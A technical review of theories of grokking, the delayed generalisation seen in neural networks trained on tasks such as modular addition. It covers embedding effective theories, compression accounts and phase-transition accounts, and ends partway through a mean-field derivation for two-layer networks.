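# Grokking as compression and as a phase transition: theories of delayed generalisation and their tests

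## What grokking is and what a theory of it must explain

Grokking is the delayed onset of generalisation in a neural network. Early in training, the network gets nearly every training example right but does little better than guessing on unseen examples. Further training has no visible effect for a long time, and then accuracy on the unseen examples rises as well, often to almost 100%. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, divide such a run into memorisation, a plateau and generalisation.

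Training changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. The plateau is strange because the loss is already close to zero there and so has little effect on the weights. An engineer looking at the curves at this point would see ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does not generalise, and would probably stop the run.

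### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of binary operations such as addition, division or the composition of permutations. The networks had two layers and roughly 400,000 parameters. Each training example is one equation, a ∘ b = c, where a, b and c are arbitrary symbols. The network is given no digits or ordering, so it can learn a symbol's properties only from the equations that contain it. The researchers compare the task to a Sudoku.

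In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of all pairs. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling.

The delay depends heavily on the training fraction, the share of all possible pairs that the network trains on. For the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues measured the number of steps from the start of training until test accuracy first reached 99%. With 25 to 30% of the pairs in the training set, each percentage point less data raised the median time by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over five points. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. At high training fractions, training and test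 accuracy rise nearly together, so there is no grokking. For some operations, the networks did not generalise within the step budget. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they had only memorised the training data by the end, even with 95% of the pairs in the training set.

Grokking is most extreme on small algebraic tables, but it also occurs elsewhere. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes weaker grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, in a slightly non-standard training set-up. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in Gaussian processes and in linear regression. The linear example was specially constructed, with two training points, three spurious input dimensions, and initial weights biased against the one informative input. Still, it means that no explanation specific to transformers, or even to neural networks, can cover every case.

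### Modular addition

Most of the theories use modular addition as their test case. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 5, the complete task fits in a small table. If an experimenter holds out the ten entries in bold for testing, the other 15 form the training set, and the training fraction is 60%.

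| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 0 |
| a = 2 | **2** | 3 | **4** | 0 | **1** |
| a = 3 | 3 | **4** | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | **1** | 2 | **3** |

The 15 training pairs alone don't determine the values in the bold cells. There are 5¹⁰ ways to fill them, almost ten million, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. A network that has only stored its training pairs could produce any of these tables.

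A network can also compute the answer, with cosines and sines. It can represent the numbers 0 to p − 1 as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence runs round the circle. Each point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding a and b then means adding their angles, which the network can do with products and sums because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, with a similar identity for the sine. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. For example, if p = 5 and k = 1, the unseen pair (2, 4) has angles of 144° and 288°. Their sum is 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of the number 1. Candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score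 0.31, and 3 and 4 score −0.81. The vector a network uses to represent an input symbol is called the symbol's embedding. Training adjusts embeddings like any other weights, and in this solution they lie on a circle.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a trained network doing this. They analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs, and found that it used five of the 56 available frequencies. One frequency would be enough in principle, but at p = 113 the right answer would then score only about 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so the right answer scores clearly highest when several frequencies are summed. Deleting the five frequencies from the network's outputs reduced performance to chance, while deleting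 everything else improved it slightly.

The same kind of solution has been derived mathematically for simpler networks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit periodic weights with which a two-layer network performs modular addition. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks that square their hidden values and have at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. If such a network separates right from wrong answers on the full table by the widest possible margin, every unit has cosine-shaped weights and every frequency occurs at least once. At p = 113 this network would use all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer uses five, so networks can share the circular idea but differ a good deal in how they implement it.

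None of this explains the delay. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Fourier analysis, the mathematics of such waves, shows that a compact solution exists but not whether training will find it quickly.

### Why at all, why late, and when

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) is organised around three questions that, with small changes, can be used to compare all the theories: why the network generalises at all, why it does so late, and when it will happen.

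A theory of grokking must explain why the network generalises at all. The ten million completed tables above all have the same training loss, so something else must favour the right one. The embedding theory of Liu and colleagues attributes this to the training pairs, which can force the embeddings into a regular pattern, while compression theories attribute it to a general bias towards simple functions.

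A theory of grokking must identify a slow process that leads to generalisation and explain what keeps it going once the training loss is near zero. One early idea was that the network drifts at random among the solutions that fit the training data until it hits one that generalises. Bertolotti and Cazzola call this "stumbling in the dark" and cite as evidence against it experiments by Barak and colleagues on sparse parity, a task in which a few unknown bits of a long input determine the answer. If the search were random, some starting weights or data orderings should have led to much faster learning than others, and running several copies at once should have helped. Barak and colleagues found neither effect, but they did find a hidden quantity that improved continuously while accuracy stayed flat.

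Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern on modular addition. Their network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the circuit (a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation) for the circular rule. Test loss dropped only after that, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. This suggests that the network changes steadily during the plateau, even though the change doesn't show up in its accuracy.

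To explain when grokking happens, a theory must predict quantitatively how the grokking time, the number of steps until test accuracy passes a stated threshold, depends on the training fraction, the learning rate and other settings. It must also predict whether there is a critical training fraction below which generalisation never occurs. The original data allow two readings. Power and colleagues describe an exponential increase in training time as the dataset shrinks, while Liu and colleagues describe a divergence as it approaches a critical size. If the increase is exponential, the grokking time is finite at every training fraction, so long enough training always leads to generalisation, whereas if the time diverges, no amount of training is enough below the critical size. Experiments with a fixed step limit have trouble distinguishing the two, because a network that would have grokked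 after the limit, say at step ten million, gives the same result as one that never would.

How the delay is measured also matters. Zhao divides the training time needed to reach high test accuracy by the time needed to reach high training accuracy, while Miller and colleagues take the difference between the two times. A change that doubles both times doubles the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged.

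### Weight decay, fixed features and learned features

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, is an obvious candidate for what changes the network during the plateau. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the change from the loss. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so a weight that the loss no longer affects falls to about 37% of its value in 1,000 steps. Once the training loss is nearly flat, weight decay can change the weights more than the loss does. The network then drifts towards solutions that still fit the training data but have smaller weights. On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the amount of data that networks needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training procedure.

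Weight decay can hardly be the whole explanation, though. Power and colleagues trained their well-known division network without it to show how late generalisation can come, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a measure against overfitting). These results may be compatible because some optimisers regularise implicitly, through instabilities late in training that abruptly move the weights to a new region. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that, in a model simple enough to solve, grokking occurs without weight decay (λ = 0), and too much weight decay prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy.

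Their source of delay is a difference in speed between two kinds of learning, and a related idea runs through much of the literature under the names lazy and rich training. In lazy training the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the network's output f is practically linear in the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

In lazy training, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, set by the random initial weights, and training only changes how they are combined. In rich training, the features themselves change. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes this difference measurable. It is the matrix with entries K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), and each entry reflects how far a small training step on example x′ moves the output on example x. The NTK stays constant in lazy training but changes in rich training.

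Random features are often rich enough to distinguish all the training pairs, so a lazy network can fit them quickly. But those features aren't arranged around a circle, so the fit generalises poorly to unseen pairs. Learning the circular features takes longer because it requires coordinated changes in several layers. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, observed that wave-like structure in a simple network's NTK continued to form after training accuracy had reached its maximum, as this explanation requires.

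### Compression

Weight decay favours small weights, which may only be a proxy for a more general kind of simplicity. Miller and colleagues write the objective of learning as error plus complexity. When the plateau begins, the training error is already zero, but the complexity can still fall. A network compresses when it fits the training data equally well with a simpler function, meaning one with a shorter description. The number of weights stays the same, and the file on disk need not shrink.

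A list of answers for 30% of the table at p = 113 has about 3,830 entries of just under seven bits each, or some 26,000 bits, and it grows with every pair added to the training set. The rule "add and take the remainder" has the same length for any training set. If training favours short descriptions, it should therefore favour the rule once the training set is large enough. The underlying assumption, which Bertolotti and Cazzola call the Occam's razor hypothesis, is that when two settings of the weights fit equally well, the more complex one has the higher test loss.

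A compression theory of grokking needs a way to measure a model's complexity. The natural measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the model, but it is impractical to compute. Description length, the length of the shortest message that communicates the parameters, is more manageable. Even so, a rule that a mathematician can write in one line may require many precise weights in a particular network. Researchers therefore use proxies for complexity, and how well a compression theory can be tested depends on its proxy.

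### Phases, jumps and crossovers

Other accounts use tools from physics. An effective theory keeps only a few variables and is meant to predict large-scale behaviour. Liu and colleagues, for instance, replace the real training loss with a simpler one that depends only on the embeddings. From it they get trends and thresholds, but not exact values.

An order parameter is a measured quantity whose value identifies a system's phase. For water, density can serve as the order parameter. At normal pressure and 100 °C, water is either a liquid or a vapour about 1,600 times less dense, with no stable state in between. In a first-order transition like this one, two distinct states become equally favoured at a critical setting, and the order parameter jumps from one state's value to the other's. Very clean water can stay liquid for a while above 100 °C and then boil all at once, and a network stuck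 in a memorising state might behave similarly. The density gap narrows as the pressure rises and closes at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Heating water through exactly that point gives a continuous transition, in which the density does not jump but fluctuations grow without limit. At still higher pressures, heating lowers the density quickly but smoothly, however large the vessel, and physicists call this a crossover.

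A steep curve at a single system size cannot distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because every curve from a finite system is smooth when examined closely enough. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to much of the writing on grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They propose enlarging the system to see whether the change keeps sharpening and the fluctuations keep growing, or whether both level off. For modular addition, they use the modulus p as the system size.

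Accuracy is a poor order parameter. Zhao describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test pair, while some wrong answer stays slightly more probable. Its accuracy is zero throughout, but a little more of the same gradual improvement would raise it to 100%.

The word "transition" is also confusing because it is used in two senses. Some authors mean a change over training time in one network, with fixed data and settings. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses it this way to describe a statistic of the training gradients that rises continuously during a run and ends near 1.2. Others train many networks to the end and mean a change in the final state as the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network varies. Bi and colleagues, for example, vary the training fraction. Only the second sense matches what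 physicists mean by a phase transition.

An abrupt change during training does not imply a jump in the final state as a setting such as weight decay varies, or vice versa. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, the weight θ on the one informative input approximately follows the equation dθ/ds = θ(1 − β − θ), where s is rescaled time and β is the effective strength of weight decay. From a tiny starting value, θ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply to its final level, much like a grokking curve. That final level is 1 − β for β below 1 and zero above, so it falls continuously as weight decay increases. Conversely, a first-order transition in the final state determines which solution is favoured in the long run, but not how many steps the network needs to leave the other one. An equilibrium theory of two-layer networks could therefore predict the phases correctly without predicting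 the grokking time.

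## Derivation from the task: how training pairs fix the embeddings

Giving the same answer for 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 restricts where a network can place its embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Liu and colleagues built their effective theory on this constraint. Whenever two training pairs have the same sum, the embeddings must satisfy one more equation. With enough equations, only one arrangement remains, and it also gives the right answers for many unseen pairs.

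### Equal sums and parallelograms

The theory describes a toy model that is much simpler than a transformer. It represents each whole number from 0 to p − 1 by a trainable embedding. For the pair (i, j) it adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small ordinary network that outputs the answer:

(i, j) → Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

The task is plain addition, without taking the remainder. The order of the two numbers does not affect the vector sum, so Liu and colleagues treat (i, j) and (j, i) as one pair, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 pairs. In one version of the task, the target for each answer is a fixed random vector, so the targets do not show that 14 lies between 13 and 15.

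Take two training pairs with the same sum, i + j = m + n, and assume that the training loss is zero. The decoder then outputs the correct vector for both pairs, and because the sums are equal this is the same vector: Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ) = Dec(Eₘ + Eₙ). Assume also that the decoder is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Equal outputs then imply equal inputs:

Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ.

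The midpoint between the embeddings of i and j is also the midpoint between those of m and n, so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram. Two training pairs with different sums cannot form a parallelogram at zero loss, because the decoder would have to give two different outputs for the same input.

Suppose that (6, 8) is in the training set and (5, 9) is not. If the four embeddings form a parallelogram, the decoder receives for (5, 9) exactly the input that it already maps to 14, and the network gets the unseen pair right. The parallelogram can arise even though (5, 9) is missing, because equations from other pairs may imply it. Liu and colleagues show this for p = 6, where there are 21 pairs:

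- (0, 4) and (1, 3) have the same sum, so E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁. Likewise (1, 5) and (2, 4) give E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂. Together these imply E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, although neither (0, 5) nor (2, 3) is a training pair. If (0, 5) now joins the training set, the network can also answer (2, 3).
- (0, 2) and (1, 1) put the embedding of 1 halfway between those of 0 and 2. With the earlier equations, 4 then lies halfway between 3 and 5.
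- (2, 4) and (3, 3) put 3 halfway between 2 and 4. All six embeddings now lie on a straight line at equal distances, Eₖ = a + kb for some vectors a and b.

The paper counts eight samples here, but (2, 4) appears twice among them, so seven pairs are enough to fix the line.

Placing all the embeddings on one line does not guarantee that the network generalises to every pair. The seven training pairs contain only the sums 2, 4 and 6, so the decoder has not been trained on any other answer. Of the 14 remaining pairs, the theory guarantees a correct answer only for (2, 2). For each other sum, the network needs at least one training pair before the regular embeddings can help.

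### Measuring the structure

Liu and colleagues use the representation quality index (RQI) to measure how regular the embeddings are. Correct addition over the full table allows three parallelograms at p = 4 and 70 at p = 10. The RQI is the share of these that the trained embeddings form, within a small tolerance. It is 1 for embeddings evenly spaced on a line and almost always 0 for random embeddings.

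The parallelograms also give a predicted accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs that are in the training set or form a parallelogram with a training pair. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, this prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy over the whole range of training fractions. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the toy model, because the prediction uses the embeddings and the training set but not the decoder.

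The RQI is a stricter measure than accuracy. Liu and colleagues report an RQI of only 0.6 with 90% validation accuracy in an example with p = 11 and two-dimensional embeddings. The model can get an unseen pair right if just one parallelogram connects it to a training pair, even if the others are missing. The RQI fails in high dimensions, where embeddings can be perfectly regular along one direction and random along all the others. The RQI is then near 0, but the model still generalises well if the decoder uses only the regular direction.

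### A loss for the embeddings alone

The parallelogram argument describes the end of training under ideal conditions. To estimate how long training takes, Liu and colleagues use their simplified loss on the embeddings, the effective loss:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀, with Z₀ = Σ |Eₖ|².

Here ℓ₀ is the average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over all the parallelograms that the training pairs require. The loss is zero when Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ for every one of them. Without the division by Z₀, the loss could also reach zero if all the embeddings shrank to the same point.

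Gradient descent on ℓ_eff conserves Z₀. Multiplying all embeddings by a common factor leaves ℓ_eff unchanged, so its gradient has no component that would scale them all together. The paper also states that the sum of all embeddings is conserved, but its proof omits a term proportional to that sum, so the sum stays constant only if it starts at zero. The theory uses embeddings centred on zero, which meet this condition.

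Near the end of training the dynamics become linear. Each coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so it is enough to follow one coordinate and collect its p values in a list R. Then

dR/dt = −HR,

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀. (The exact equation has a further term, which fades as ℓ₀ approaches zero.) The solution is a sum of independent patterns, and each decays as e^(−λᵢt) at a rate given by an eigenvalue λᵢ of H. The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching a line leaves all its parallelograms closed. The third, λ₃, belongs to the slowest deviation from the line. Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate. It is unrelated to the strength of weight decay, λ. With learning rate η for the embeddings, the slowest deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(λ₃η) steps, counted from the start of training.

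The rate is easy to work out by hand for p = 4. The table uses embeddings with a variance of 1 and η = 0.001.

| Training pairs | Equations | λ₃ | 1/(λ₃η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), (1, 1) | E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ | 0 | infinite |
| the same, with (1, 3), (2, 2) | also E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂ | 0.5 | 2,000 steps |
| the same, with (0, 3), (1, 2) | also E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂ | 1 | 1,000 steps |

With one equation, the embedding of 3 can be anywhere and the line never forms. Two equations fix the line. The last equation follows from the other two, so it doesn't change the final arrangement, but it doubles the rate at which the embeddings approach it. The theory thus explains the dependence on data: too few equations leave λ₃ at zero, and redundant ones speed up convergence.

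### The critical fraction at p = 10

For random training sets at p = 10, Liu and colleagues computed the probability that the equations leave the line as the only solution. This probability changes sharply at a training fraction of about 0.4. The paper gives no formula for this value, but a simple count gives a close estimate.

If k training pairs share a sum, they supply k − 1 independent equations. A training set of m pairs that covers S different sums therefore supplies at most m − S. The equations still hold when all p unknown positions are shifted or stretched together, so fixing the line up to those changes takes p − 2 equations, or eight at p = 10. At a training fraction of 0.4, 22 of the 55 pairs are chosen at random and cover on average about 13.7 of the 19 possible sums, which leaves about 8.3 equations. The average is about five equations at a fraction of 0.3 and about twelve at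 0.5.

The line requires enough equations, but having enough does not guarantee it, because some may repeat what others already imply. Some answers are also still missing at the threshold. With 22 random training pairs, about a third of the unseen pairs have a sum that occurs nowhere in the training set.

Trained networks showed the same threshold. Liu and colleagues recorded how many steps the embeddings needed to reach an RQI above 0.95, up to a limit of 10,000, and found an abrupt change at 0.4. The theory implies that more steps would not have helped the runs that failed to reach this RQI, because λ₃ is exactly zero for nearly all training sets below the threshold.

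Above the threshold, the predicted and measured times agree less closely. In a sample run, the theoretical and the trained embeddings both settled into a line after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, by similar but not identical paths. Across many runs, training sets with a larger λ₃ needed fewer steps, as the theory predicts. The published comparison uses the line 1/(2λ₃η), half the value in the text, and even so the paper calls the agreement only qualitative. It suggests that the gap may arise because the theory leaves out the decoder.

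### Larger tables

The number of equations needed grows in proportion to p, while the number of available pairs grows with p², so the critical fraction in the toy model should fall as p increases. If all 2p − 1 sums occur in the training set, p − 2 equations require 3p − 3 pairs, or a fraction of about 6/p. At p = 97 this is 0.06, or 288 of 4,753 pairs. Allowing for sums missing by chance lowers the estimate to about 4.4/p, or 0.045 at p = 97.

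Real networks usually need far more training pairs than this count. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the pairs at p = 113, and Bi and colleagues place the threshold for their transformer near 40% for primes up to 397. The good match at p = 10 therefore doesn't justify using the count to predict the threshold in other networks. The count gives a minimum below which the training pairs cannot determine the embeddings.

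Such fractions are not always directly comparable, because most experiments count (a, b) and (b, a) as separate pairs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) calculates that a random 40% of ordered pairs includes at least one order of about 64% of the unordered pairs. By the same reasoning, the toy model's threshold of 0.4 corresponds to about 23% of ordered pairs.

When p is large enough, another requirement takes more training pairs than the count does. Every number must occur in at least one training pair, since otherwise no equation involves its embedding. If the pairs are chosen at random, this takes a fraction of roughly (ln p)/p, which is 0.047 at p = 97. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proved a result of the same form for two-layer networks. In that analysis, each hidden unit climbs an energy function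 whose peaks are the useful features, which for modular addition are single frequencies. A training set of order p log p pairs preserves these peaks with high probability, so the sufficient fraction falls as (log p)/p. In experiments with 2,048 hidden units, the fraction that networks needed followed this curve closely.

Tian's experiments also show that the outcome depends on the learning rate as well as the data. At p = 127 with 20% of the pairs, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found the frequencies, while a network with a rate of 0.005 memorised the training pairs. The favourable scaling also depends on the network learning features. According to *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), networks in the lazy regime, where features stay practically fixed, need a constant fraction of the table, whatever its size.

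In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) extend the counting idea to yes-or-no relations by measuring the information in the task. A network needs at least b examples to identify a relation that takes b bits to describe, because each answer supplies at most one bit. The relation "equal modulo 3" on 30 numbers takes about 48 bits, so the network needs at least about 48 examples, or 5% of the 900 ordered pairs. Accuracy in their networks rose at roughly this scale, though it took somewhat more examples than the minimum. The excess shrank when they built the right structure into the decoder, for instance by giving it only the squared difference of the two embeddings. A flexible decoder also has to learn from the data what kind of relation it is fitting.

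All these counts assume that training searches for a regular solution. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised assumption that leads to one, namely that training with weight decay ends at weights that fit the training pairs by a fixed margin with the smallest possible total norm. Their network also adds two embeddings before a hidden layer. They proved that, for modular addition and every other finite operation that is associative, commutative and invertible, even the worst of these solutions approaches perfect accuracy as the table grows, at any fixed training fraction. For random tables in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column, no learning method can do this from the training pairs alone.

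In experiments at p = 97, scrambling the names of the inputs and outputs made the addition table look random, but networks still memorised and then generalised in all 30 runs, with a median accuracy of 100%. On tables without the hidden addition structure, 24 runs ended with accuracy below 0.14%. On the scrambled addition tables, about 93% of the variation in when networks generalised came from the random seed used for training. Analysing the task can therefore show that a network should generalise, but the starting weights seem to strongly affect when it does.

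### What the missing decoder does

Liu and colleagues derive their effective loss from a real one only for a linear decoder that learns infinitely slowly. In that limit, two embedding sums with the same correct answer attract each other like the ends of a spring, and adding up the spring energies gives ℓ₀. Grokking, however, starts with a decoder that learns quickly. Once this decoder maps several separate points to the same correct answer, the training loss is zero and no longer pulls the points together, but the effective loss still does.

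So the theory contains no memorisation, and λ₃ sets the time from the start of training to generalisation, not the length of the plateau. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to a competition between the embeddings and the decoder, and they map the outcomes across training settings in diagrams with four phases. A small experiment at p = 4 shows the effect of this competition. In theory, the training set forced the embeddings onto a line, but trained networks also ended in all the partly regular arrangements. The embeddings formed more parallelograms when their learning rate was ten times the decoder's than when it was a tenth of it.

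Baek and colleagues put the decoder into the equations. They consider two embeddings that belong together, with c measuring the distance between them and s the slope of the decoder along the line that joins them. The slope pulls the embeddings together, and the distance in turn flattens the slope. Throughout this process the quantity

s²/(2η_dec) − c²/η_emb

stays constant, where η_dec and η_emb are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. If it is positive, the distance goes to zero and the embeddings merge. If it is negative, the slope goes to zero first and they remain apart, which amounts to memorisation. The starting weights and the two learning rates thus decide the outcome in advance.

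The experimental support is weaker than the paper suggests. In the formula, the outcome depends on the ratio of the learning rates, whereas the paper's rule of thumb from its experiments is that their product must stay below about 10⁻⁷. The race between slope and distance may well be real, but a limit on the product is a different condition from the one derived.

### From lines to circles

For modular addition, the parallelogram equations can only be solved by making all the embeddings identical. The equations require an equal step from each number to the next, and p steps must lead back to the embedding of 0, so the step must be zero. Networks avoid this by using a decoder that is not injective.

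When the embeddings lie on a circle, the sum Eᵢ + Eⱼ lies on a line through the centre. The line's direction depends only on i + j, while the sum's distance from the centre depends on i − j. Pairs for which i + j has the same remainder therefore give different points on the same line. A decoder can divide the plane into wedges around the centre and treat all the points in a wedge alike. Liu and colleagues concede that their distance measure does not fit this case, and suggest one that counts points in the same wedge as close.

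Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, proposed forces that do produce circles. The model is again a decoder acting on the sum of two embeddings, but here the embeddings are two-dimensional and the task is addition modulo 17. Sums with the same remainder attract each other, and sums with different remainders repel each other more strongly the closer they are. A third force, called alignment, acts along the direction from the centre and lines up sums with the same remainder. Muşat attributes it to weight decay, which keeps the decoder's weights small and so makes their direction matter most. In simulation, 17 particles moving under these forces alone formed circles and grids like those in the trained networks. Doubling the alignment force raised the number of circles from 17 to 56 in 100 simulations. Muşat chose the forces by plausible argument instead of deriving them from the loss,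 so the simulation shows that they can produce these shapes, but not that training works this way.

Circles also appeared in a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53 with 256-dimensional embeddings. After 1,000 steps it had memorised the training pairs, but validation accuracy was 10%, and a plot of the two directions in which the embeddings varied most showed no pattern. After 20,000 steps validation accuracy was 100% and the same kind of plot showed a circle. The first few such directions contained enough information for 99% accuracy. These results agree qualitatively with the theory but do not test its equations, because the network is not designed to add its embeddings and does not satisfy the theory's assumptions about the decoder.

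Some of the embeddings' structure can also form after accuracy rises. In the same transformer, the effective dimension of the embeddings increased until generalisation and fell steeply only afterwards. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) likewise found that embeddings keep simplifying after the jump in accuracy. Measurements taken at the jump overstated the complexity of the final solution by a factor of three to five.

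### Other groups, and tests of cause

A group is a set with an associative operation that can always be undone. If the order of the elements matters, vector addition cannot represent the operation, because a sum is the same in either order. For the six permutations of three objects, Liu and colleagues therefore used 3 × 3 matrices as embeddings and multiplied them before the decoder. The analogue of a parallelogram is an equality between two matrix products. Deducing a new equality takes three known ones, compared with two for addition. The threshold rose to half of the 36 ordered pairs, judged by the best run at each training fraction. Measured accuracy was often higher than predicted from these equalities, which suggests that the networks had an additional way to generalise.

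In both cases the researchers built the operation into the model, so the network only has to learn what to add or multiply. Some later experiments do not build it in. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs formed from the 120 permutations of five objects. From the multiplication table alone, they calculated that the embeddings should end up in one of two equally good subspaces, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. For modular addition, their method gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency, which form the familiar circle.

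Jeong and colleagues knew beforehand which subspace the embeddings would end up in, so they could test whether it matters for generalisation. Ordinary networks memorised after a median of 390 steps and generalised after 64,050. When the embeddings and output weights were confined to the subspace from the start, the median time to generalise fell to 150 steps, before the network had fitted its training set. When the embeddings kept only enough information to tell even permutations from odd ones, no network could answer more than one pair in 60 correctly, as Jeong and colleagues had proved in advance. These experiments are stronger evidence than watching a circle form, because they change the embeddings and observe the effect on generalisation. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports the opposite intervention, in which the embedding weights were frozen at their random starting values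 and grokking did not occur.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied the same division of labour in networks without any intervention, separating the final linear layer from the earlier layers on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. The earlier layers improved slowly and steadily from the start, while the final layer quickly fitted the training set using their current outputs. This matches the slow relaxation in the effective theory better than a sudden reorganisation of the embeddings would. Slow learning of embeddings cannot be the only route to grokking, though, since the Gaussian processes of Miller and colleagues grok with no embeddings to learn.

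Even where the embeddings are decisive, nobody has derived the grokking delay from the task alone. Jeong and colleagues found that the delay shortens as the starting embeddings move closer to the target subspace. They propose a power law for this relationship, but they fit all three of its constants to the observed grokking times.

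## Derivation from equilibrium statistical mechanics: a first-order transition in two-layer networks

The embedding theory follows training over time but leaves out the decoder. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) model both layers of a two-layer network, but only in the state it reaches after long training. Their theory describes how that state depends on the amount of data, the noise in training and the width of the network. For two tasks, they find that the final state changes through a first-order phase transition, and they conjecture that such transitions underlie grokking.

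### From noisy training to a probability distribution

Plain gradient descent comes to rest at one setting of the weights, which depends on where it started. Rubin and colleagues use Langevin dynamics instead, in which every training step also gives each weight a small random push. The weights then never come to rest. After long enough, though, the fraction of time they spend in each region stops changing, and the starting weights no longer matter. Physicists call this state equilibrium. The probability of finding the network at a setting θ of all its weights is then

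P(θ) ∝ exp(−E(θ)/T),

where E is the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty, and T measures the strength of the random pushes. If E is lower by 3T at one setting than at another, the first setting is e³, or about 20, times as probable. For a type of solution, the total probability counts, so a solution that very many settings implement can outweigh a slightly better one that needs exact weights.

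Without training data, only weight decay opposes the random pushes, and each weight follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Rubin and colleagues set the decay so that the variance is σ_w²/d for the weights from the d inputs and σ_a²/N for the output weights of the N hidden neurons. Training data reshape the distribution by an amount that depends on the noise strength σ². The calculation is the same as in Bayesian statistics, with the Gaussians as the prior.

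A network may not reach equilibrium in a reasonable time. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) review the reasons for doubt in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. They worry little about a rugged loss landscape when the network has more weights than examples, but they accept that drift among the many weight settings with almost no loss could be slow. They report that in practice networks' outputs settle about as fast as the loss does. Grokking fits this argument poorly, because the outputs on unseen examples keep changing long after the training loss has settled.

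### The action of a single neuron

The network in the main experiment has 700 hidden neurons with 150 input weights each. All 105,000 weights depend on one another because every neuron contributes to the same output. In a wide network, however, each neuron contributes very little, so to a good approximation it depends on the others only through their average effect. This mean-field approximation reduces a problem with 105,000 variables to a problem about a single typical neuron.

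The network computes f(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), where wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ is its output weight and φ is a fixed curve, the activation function. The action S(w) of a neuron is minus the logarithm of the probability that it has input weights w. Low action means high probability, so the minima of the action are the states in which one typically finds a neuron. For a training set of n examples, the theory gives

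S(w) = d|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) J², with J = Σ t(x) φ(w · x),

where the sum runs over the training examples and t(x) is the remaining error, the target minus the network's average output, divided by σ².

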